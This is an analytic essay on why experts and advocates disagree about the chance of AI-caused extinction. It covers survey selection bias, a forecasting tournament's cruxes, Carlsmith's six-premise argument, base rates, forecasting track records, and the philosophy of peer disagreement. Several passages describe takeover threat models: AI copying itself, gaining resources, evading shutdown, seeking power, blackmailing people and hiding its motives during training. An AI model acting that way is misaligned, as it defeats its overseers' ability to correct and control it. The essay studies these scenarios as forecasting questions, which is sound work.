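We can make a similar calculation with real answers. If each person's chance of speaking out is proportional to her estimate, the mean among those who speak is

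μ + σ²/μ,

where μ is the mean of everyone's estimates and σ is their standard deviation. If the respondents to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 had spoken out in this way, the speakers' mean would have been 16.2 + 23²/16.2, or about 49%, against 16.2% for everyone. The safety leaders' mean in February 2026 was 34%, so selection of this kind could account for the whole difference between the two averages, even if it were a good deal weaker than the formula assumes.

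That doesn't show that selection does explain the gap between advocates and surveyed experts, and LeCun is an obvious exception to the assumption that the people who speak out are the worried ones. People who are sure there is no danger also speak out, and perhaps the quiet ones are those in the middle. Still, a very low estimate can't offset a very high one in an average. If the typical estimate is 10%, an estimate of 0% is only 10 points below it, while an estimate of 95% is 85 points above.

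Press coverage probably adds to the effect. Scientific American observed that headlines about the 2023 survey all focused on a 5% chance of extinction, although the survey covered many other subjects. Journalists may also prefer individuals who give striking numbers, but this is conjecture.

The people who speak out may still be right. Authorities shouldn't ignore a report of a crack in a dam just because someone who finds a crack is more likely to call than someone who finds none.

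### The guest list of the February 2026 poll

The organisers of the February 2026 poll wrote that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserved attention. The published results also cover only the 59 attendees who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

One critic went further and said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views, given them memos by some of its most prominent members, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

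An organiser accepted that the attendees had similar views, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had influenced them much. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some highlighted memos proved less popular than others. The organiser also thought many people had filled in the survey before reading the memos, but acknowledged not having the full data.

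The critic was mainly concerned with the poll's support for more work on people using AI to seize power, which several of the memos had recommended. Reading the memos could easily have changed what attendees thought should be funded. It seems less likely to have changed their estimates of the overall risk, which remained very far apart.

The choice of guests could have shifted those estimates in either direction. Another commenter named several schools of thought that he considered distinct from the people invited, including people close to Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. More guests from the first two groups would probably have raised the average, and more academics would probably have lowered it. An attendee replied that about half of the listed schools had been decently represented.

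The effect on dates is easier to predict. People who expect AGI to take a century have less reason to make AI safety their career. People who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would go to a summit on existential risk. So the leaders may agree closely on dates in the early 2030s partly because of who attended.

### Incentives

Money could influence both the surveys and the advocates. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 ESPAI round, and Scientific American reports that some researchers suspect the survey's backers in the effective altruism movement of influencing its questions about extinction. That suspicion is conjecture. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only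 to reintroduce it. Her answer is convincing about deliberate distortion, but funders can also affect which surveys exist by supporting people who already think extinction is worth asking about.

AI companies have conflicting incentives, since talking about danger may make their products seem powerful but also frighten customers and investors. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the risk seriously, so an employee who came to think it negligible would be undermining the case for her own job, as would an engineer at an AI company who came to think it was 50%. These pressures are all plausible, but we can't tell from someone's motive how far it has changed her estimate.

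Concern for reputation could also push estimates up or down, though both effects are conjecture. A professor who privately puts the risk at 20% may say nothing for fear of looking foolish, while someone whose colleagues all say 50% may be embarrassed to say 2%. This should affect ESPAI less than public statements, because AI Impacts promises to anonymise the results.

Some people with inside experience claim that AI company staff are more worried than outsiders realise. Coxon's resignation statement and Marks's remark about senior employees are on record, but they are two people's impressions of their colleagues, which outsiders can't check. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies, using ESPAI's wording, would show whether those impressions are right.

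## Why people who share the arguments still disagree

People who speak out about AI and people who ignore surveys about it may have heard different arguments. If that explains the gap between their estimates, the gap should narrow once each side learns the other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this after its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and AI specialists had barely changed one another's views. Some readers of the results had suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments for worry.

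### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for it. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put that chance above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Rosenberg also published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

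The institute chose people whose views were far apart, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree. The project can still test whether long discussion narrows a gap of this kind.

Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and most attended three question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

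Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment, which ESPAI includes, would not count on its own.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
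|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After all that, the most worried sceptic was still below the least worried member of the concerned group.

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4. Only one mentioned anything like a sceptic's argument, saying they now better understood how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

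When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' median estimates were 32% and 1%. So the dispute also wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive on remote islands.

### What each side understood

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations: that the groups didn't understand each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about questions much broader than AI.

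The researchers found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement. At the end of the study, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics' list of reasons for worry closely matched the concerned participants' own list. It included fast progress, the lack of any known way to give AI the goals its makers intend, and commercial pressure to hurry. The concerned participants could likewise explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for extinction risk is mostly theoretical.

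This is a fairly weak test of understanding. Someone can list an argument without seeing why anybody finds it convincing, and the institute compared the lists itself instead of asking each side to grade the other's summaries. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, the comparison rules out the idea that superforecasters gave low numbers because they hadn't heard about the problem.

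The sceptics took the risk seriously too. One wrote that for people like them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance was 1% or 25%.

### Questions that 2030 could answer

The groups next looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change someone's estimate for 2100. They and the institute's staff proposed about 250. Participants spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of these and about an hour per question on four, estimating how likely each event was and how high they would put the overall risk if it happened.

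These are the group medians for some of the more revealing events. Before taking any of these events into account, the median sceptic put the overall risk at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
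| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

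Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this has less to do with deference than with evidence, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something important has probably happened. By the same logic, the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds. In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters put the probability of even a catastrophe much smaller than extinction well below 5%.

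The question that would bring the two sides closest together is the one about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who are 22.7 points apart. If testers find these abilities, the two would be 30.3 points apart, and if not, 19.2. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22.2% chance that testers will find them, so the expected gap is

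0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

That is one point less than today. On Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%, or 1.2 points. Most of the reduction comes from the worried person becoming less worried if nothing turns up by 2030, and hardly any from the sceptic becoming alarmed.

It would have been surprising to find a question that did much better. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. So someone who thinks the risk is tiny can't also expect to be persuaded otherwise. If she puts it at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

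The institute didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which could matter much more than any one of them. The answers also varied between versions of the same question. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would rise to 37% if AI killed people in two separate events. In the longer version it would fall to 17%, perhaps because people who thought for longer expected the deaths to shock governments into acting. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

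Economic growth turned out to be a poor crux, because people could agree about it and still disagree about the risk of extinction. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimates of the risk, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some saw such growth as proof that people can control powerful AI, and others saw it as proof that dangerous AI is near.

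### The next thousand years

The gap shrank when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| Median chance that AI causes one of these | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |

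(The sceptics' separate periods add up to more than 30% because each figure is a median.)

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

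The sceptics expected obstacles over those four centuries, including a long tail of tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars, and slow progress in robotics. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The two sides seem to disagree about the danger as well as the date. The list of disasters includes some that leave everyone alive, and the groups' estimates of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 were hundreds of times apart (12% against 0.02%). Forecasts for the year 3023 also deserve very little weight, as the participants said themselves. But "sceptic" is a misleading word for someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will eventually do humanity terrible harm.

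### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

The 22 participants were unusually well read on the subject. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many were not well read on it. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Opinions fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a tool people can control and others seeing it as an agent they can't. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

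ESPAI found a similar link between how much people had thought about the subject and how worried they were, but neither survey can show whether the arguments made people worry or people who were already worried sought them out. The institute's sceptics discussed instrumental convergence at length and accepted that it was possible, yet their estimates stayed near 0.1%. Unfamiliarity may well explain some researchers' low estimates, but not all of them.

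A public event gives better evidence of cause and effect, though its audience was unusual. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

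| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

People at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, which shows that the talk attracted people who were already worried. The survey also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the estimate is conditional and probably higher than it would otherwise have been. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well were no more worried than those who didn't, unlike in Field's sample.

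The changes in people's answers are more informative than the answers themselves. An hour of argument changed the answers of most newcomers but few of the people who already knew the material, as one would expect if arguments persuade people mainly on first hearing. (The 20% of experts who became less worried were two people.) It also made the audience, especially the newcomers, more certain of their answers, so higher probabilities tended to come with more confidence in them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give the speaker's answer. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. They asked only once afterwards, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

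People's views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive progress.

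The divide could exist because company staff have seen results that academics haven't, or because people who expect explosive progress go to work where they think it will happen. The interviews can't settle this, because the comparison is between 11 current or former company researchers and nine academics, five of them doctoral students. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the final 25 through personal contacts and referrals. A sample gathered this way is reasonable for collecting people's reasons but poor for estimating how common each view is.

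### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Dividing the argument this way shows how people can accept it and still reach very different estimates of the risk.

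| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems people deploy do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
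| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Someone who gave each of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument a 90% probability would put the risk at 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With 80% for each, the risk is 26%, and with 60% it is just under 5%. So three people could all find every premise more likely than not and still reach these very different estimates. They might have trouble identifying the source of their disagreement, because they differ by at most 30 points on any premise.

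Yudkowsky distrusts this method and calls its typical failure the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Carlsmith's fifth premise needs similar care because it concerns a world where people have already deployed dangerous AI that has done a trillion dollars of damage, and those people may not be very good at stopping it.

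Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objects to the structure of its argument. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival depends on several conditions all being met, and complains that people take him to believe this about ruin. The world has to be in a state where someone could use AI to make things safe, researchers have to solve the technical problem well enough, and the organisation that builds the AI has to be capable of using it well. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, humanity's chance of survival would be 12.5%.

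In general, Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities *p* of the steps to disaster, while Soares multiplies the probabilities *q* of the steps to safety:

P(disaster) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, or P(disaster) = 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ.

A person can estimate the risk by listing the steps that must all happen for disaster, or the steps that must all happen for safety. Both methods are valid, and a consistent person would get the same answer from each. In practice, people hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, so a long list lowers the probability of the outcome it leads to. With six steps to disaster at 90% each, the risk is 53%. With six steps to safety at 90% each, the risk is 47%, even though the person who made that list is optimistic about every step.

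Soares is right that Carlsmith's total leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make a weapon. But there can be more than one route to safety too. If governments stop anyone from building superhuman AI, nobody needs to solve the technical problem, and if the technical problem turns out to be easy, even a fairly incompetent organisation might build it safely. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival is only correct if humanity needs all of them.

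### Extinction is rare

Many of the institute's sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning in either direction. They preferred to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, and wanted strong evidence before moving far from it. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. New technologies also tend to spread slowly, and people adjust to them.

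The concerned group started from different cases. On most continents, many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. On this view, humanity's survival for 3,000 centuries is not reassuring, because we have never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than ourselves. Rosenberg and colleagues write that both sides believe extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagree about which claim is extraordinary.

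Neither set of cases fits very well. For nearly all of those centuries, no technology existed that could have killed everyone. In the other set, most species survived the arrival of humans, and the mammals that went extinct had not built us and could not read our plans.

Uncertainty about which comparison to use makes a very low estimate hard to justify. Suppose someone thinks that the record of human survival is the right guide and implies a risk of 0.1%, but gives a 10% chance that the arrival of humans is the better comparison and implies 30%. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3%. To stay close to 0.1%, she would have to be well over 99% sure that she had chosen the right comparison. The same reasoning counts against near certainty of catastrophe. Someone who estimates the risk at 99% but gives a 10% chance that the sceptics' starting point is correct should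 lower her estimate to about 89%.

Many researchers may never have chosen a starting point. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field does little about the danger mostly because researchers vaguely assume things will go well until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise, and that few of them have a worked-out case for safety. This is one observer's impression, but it would explain why researchers can put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10% and carry on as before.

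### Where the two sides part

Most of these arguments are about three questions. One is how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research almost at once. They didn't think the AI would need robots, since it could pay or blackmail people to act for it. The sceptics expected factories, laws and habits to slow everything down. The divide Field and colleagues found between companies and universities is about the same question.

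People also disagree about whether training gives a system the goals its makers intend. Sceptics pointed out that few of the vast number of goals an AI could have require anybody's death. They thought deception and violence were inefficient ways to get things done, and that a system trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. Those who were concerned replied that, because of instrumental convergence, an AI could see people as obstacles without wanting them dead, and that good behaviour in training might not reflect its motives. Much of the sceptics' case in 2023 was that nobody had shown an AI seeking power outside a thought experiment, and they said they would take real demonstrations seriously.

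The two sides also disagree about whether people would respond to warnings. Sceptics expected that dangerous AI would fail visibly while it was still weak, and that people would react. That requires somebody outside the company to see the failure, but half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research to themselves. The public investigation of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was roughly what the sceptics had predicted. But the concerned participants mainly doubted that companies would give up a lead over competitors, which is much harder than publishing a report.

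The last two disagreements closely match the two premises that Carlsmith gave only 40% each. Doubling both to 80% and keeping the others unchanged would raise his total from 5% to about 21%, close to the concerned group's final estimate.

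## Past accuracy and how far to defer to the average

Carlsmith and the concerned forecasters could accept the same six premises and still disagree about two probabilities that nobody can look up. A reader who can't judge those probabilities might instead ask whose past forecasts were right. No forecast of human extinction has had an outcome that could count in a worried forecaster's favour, but many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked.

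### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In 2023, the aggregate ESPAI forecast gave AI a 50% chance by 2045 of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and a 50% chance by 2050 of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The question's examples of such problems included the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, which relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, as the official problem statement allows. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI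 solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but hardly readable.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers tested it over the following day. Dozens compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the logic.

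Human understanding lags far behind the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a readable account by December, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that producing one will probably be arduous. The institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. This matters little for scoring the forecast, which was about whether AI could solve the problem.

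Other claims are still unsettled. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed in a November paper that the fluid equations can break down with no outside force, but they haven't released a data file that others need to check the claim. OpenAI published hundreds more AI-written manuscripts in October. Klainerman, who is sceptical of much of the excitement, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but an unknown number may be wrong.

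Whether AI has reached the 2050 milestone depends on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could take a list of famous unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans". The Riemann proof doesn't qualify because, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem before Claude supplied key steps. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate because OpenAI credits it to its own system. Buckmaster has questioned whether the company drew on unpublished drafts by him and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies. But under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried, and by that standard the milestone seems unlikely to be 24 years away.

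It is less clear whether AI has reached the 2045 milestone. Its full wording requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them, but people posed the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems long ago. Klainerman argues that the creative core of mathematics is discovering concepts, and that proofs of existing conjectures don't show AI can do this. If he is right, AI has reached the milestone researchers expected later but not the one they expected sooner.

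A 50% date of 2050 doesn't rule out 2026, so the forecast wasn't simply wrong. If it had followed an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 27 years, the chance of success within three years would have been

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

Events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. Mathematics is also one of the areas where AI has advanced fastest, so judging the researchers by it in hindsight makes them look worse than they were. In the first ESPAI round, in 2016, respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in five to six years, but none could by 2022. The same respondents thought AI was less than four years from winning the World Series of Poker, and a program beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Researchers have missed in both directions, but their largest errors so far seem to be about intellectual work that AI managed earlier than they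 expected.

### How the 2022 tournament scored

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored a wider set of predictions, the short-run questions from its tournament of superforecasters and specialists. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

One of these questions was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

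The specialists did better on AI, but both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the institute found no significant difference in their accuracy over all subjects. The scores therefore don't show that either group has better judgement in general.

The institute also looked at whether the tournament's more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction, and found almost no relationship between accuracy and worry.

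Experts still seem to underestimate how fast AI is progressing. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel expects substantially too little progress. The panel's dates for AGI are therefore probably too late, unless the remaining obstacles lie in work that benchmarks don't measure.

### The advocates' record

Before the tournament began, Yudkowsky and Christiano had compared their odds on almost the same Olympiad question. They were arguing about whether AI would improve in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or fairly steadily, as Christiano expected.

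| Forecaster | Chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |
| Tournament specialists | 8.6% |
| Christiano | Below 8% |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |

Yudkowsky's forecast was the most accurate, although a probability of 16% still means that failure is about five times as likely as success. The result favours him over Christiano by at least 2 to 1, and over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1. A reader who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress would now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, though other evidence could easily outweigh this. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years' papers, and the 2025 systems failed to solve it.

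Kokotajlo and his co-authors made far more predictions, and in early 2026 they graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months (23 / 0.65) and happen around March 2028.

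Forecasters who grade themselves deserve some suspicion, but these judged their forecast to have been too fast. Together with the tournament results, this suggests that AI progress in 2025 was faster than surveyed experts had expected but slower than in one of the best-known scenarios. The same group then moved its dates earlier again because progress accelerated in 2026.

Hinton made the most famous failed prediction by anyone now warning about AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images. That is a fair account of the mistake, because software did become good at finding particular abnormalities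 in scans, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility for the result.

### From capabilities to extinction

Hinton's error shows why a good record of forecasting capabilities is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. He had a reasonable idea of what the software would learn to do, but was wrong about what would happen in hospitals once it had learned. Forecasting catastrophe requires judging both when powerful machines will exist and what they and the people around them will do afterwards. Benchmark forecasts partly test the first judgement but hardly test the second.

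A person could correctly predict every benchmark score for the next ten years and still not know whether training gives AI the aims its makers intend. Conversely, Bostrom's doubts about early arrival look worse after 2026 than they did in 2014, but that does not weaken his argument about what superintelligence might do.

More accurate forecasts of when AGI will arrive would raise some people's risk estimates, though perhaps not by much. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. The rest of the superforecasters' disagreement with the specialists isn't about timing, so an AI winning an Olympiad medal can't settle it.

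People could also build up a record on the second kind of judgement by forecasting whether testers will find by a given date that an AI evades shutdown, or whether a company will delay a release because of such a finding. Few have made such forecasts in a form that anyone can score. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses even for AGI dates, where there is much more to score.

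Yudkowsky has made one bet on the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky got his money in advance because he couldn't collect after an extinction. We can infer very little about his credence from these terms. They amount to borrowing for 13 years at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone who just wanted a loan might accept. Yudkowsky could also lose because nobody has built superhuman AI by 2030, and that wouldn't show he was wrong about what such an AI would do.

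### Disagreement between equals

Past accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whose extinction forecasts are better. Philosophers have asked what you should do when someone who seems as well placed as you to judge a question disagrees with you.

In David Christensen's standard example, from a 2007 paper, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have the same information and similar records at mental arithmetic, and neither is more tired than the other. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in her own figure and take the other's just as seriously. It would be odd for the first friend to decide that the second made the mistake just because their answers differ.

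Adam Elga defended a similar position, called the equal-weight view, in the same year. He counts someone as your peer on a question if, before working out the answer, you think you would each be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. If you then disagree, you should give each of you a 50% chance of being right. You can still conclude that the other person is wrong if you learn something new about the circumstances, such as that she was drunk, but you can't treat the disagreement itself as proof that she is unreliable.

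Elga saw that his view demands less in messy disputes than in simple ones, such as how to split a restaurant bill. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, such as what makes something a person. Each has already concluded that the other gets those questions wrong, so neither regards the other as a peer on abortion. Likewise, a sceptic who thinks the arguments about power-seeking machines are badly confused has some reason, given her own beliefs, not to give their defenders equal weight. This keeps the view from making absurd demands, but it also lets stubborn people dismiss almost anyone by listing enough connected disagreements.

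Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view leaves out the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% risk, and one person correctly says 20% while the other mistakenly says 80%. On a simple version of the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, even though only the first reasoned well. In a 2005 paper, Kelly argued that the first person may keep her view because the evidence supports it. He later gave more weight to the other person's opinion, as evidence that one may have misread the facts, but still held that the original evidence counts too.

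Kelly seems right that good reasoning should count for something, but a person who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as one who hasn't. Kelly's view is about what the better reasoner is entitled to believe, and Yudkowsky and LeCun each think they are the better reasoner on AI risk.

Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that before deferring to people, you should ask whether they would gain by correcting a mistake. Traders who spot a mispriced share can make money by buying or selling it, which quickly moves the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to beat the market. But central bank officials don't lose money when their policy is wrong. Yudkowsky thought Japan's central bank was keeping money far too tight, and in his telling the economy improved when the bank changed course.

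He also gives the example of his wife, who had severe winter depression that the usual bright lamps didn't cure. He found no study that had tried using much more light, so he filled their home with more than a hundred bulbs, which seemed to work. A researcher could have tested this cheaply, but apparently nobody had enough reason to.

The argument somewhat weakens the case for deferring to ESPAI. Machine-learning researchers get jobs by publishing papers, and nobody will promote them for estimating the chance of extinction correctly or punish them for getting it wrong. But risk advocates aren't rewarded for accuracy about extinction either, so the crowd's lack of incentive to be right is no reason to trust a particular critic instead. Yudkowsky warns that people can overuse this kind of reasoning. In the Japanese case, he was siding with one group of economists against another, which is less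 bold than it sounds. Some experts also agree with him about AI, though few are as certain as he is.

### Whether researchers and advocates are peers

Grace and colleagues point out that the surveyed researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting it. In 2023, only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. An advocate who has spent twenty years on the question has thought more about it. That should help her avoid simple mistakes, but it may also have made her attached to an answer.

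Under Elga's test, you consider whom you would expect to be wrong before you hear either answer. Here the choice is between the median estimate of several hundred AI researchers and the estimate of one person who has written about AI catastrophe for two decades. Individual oddities cancel out in the median, but the individual's estimate reflects far more work. You could consult accuracy scores for a question about next year's benchmarks, but there are none for extinction, so a reasonable person could favour either estimate.

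That doesn't mean the two are equally reliable, or that the advocate should carry as much weight as the whole profession. You could have picked many other individuals, and Christiano or Ord would have given a very different number from Yudkowsky's 95%. If you pick Yudkowsky, his estimate should get less weight to allow for the others you passed over.

### Averaging 10% and 95%

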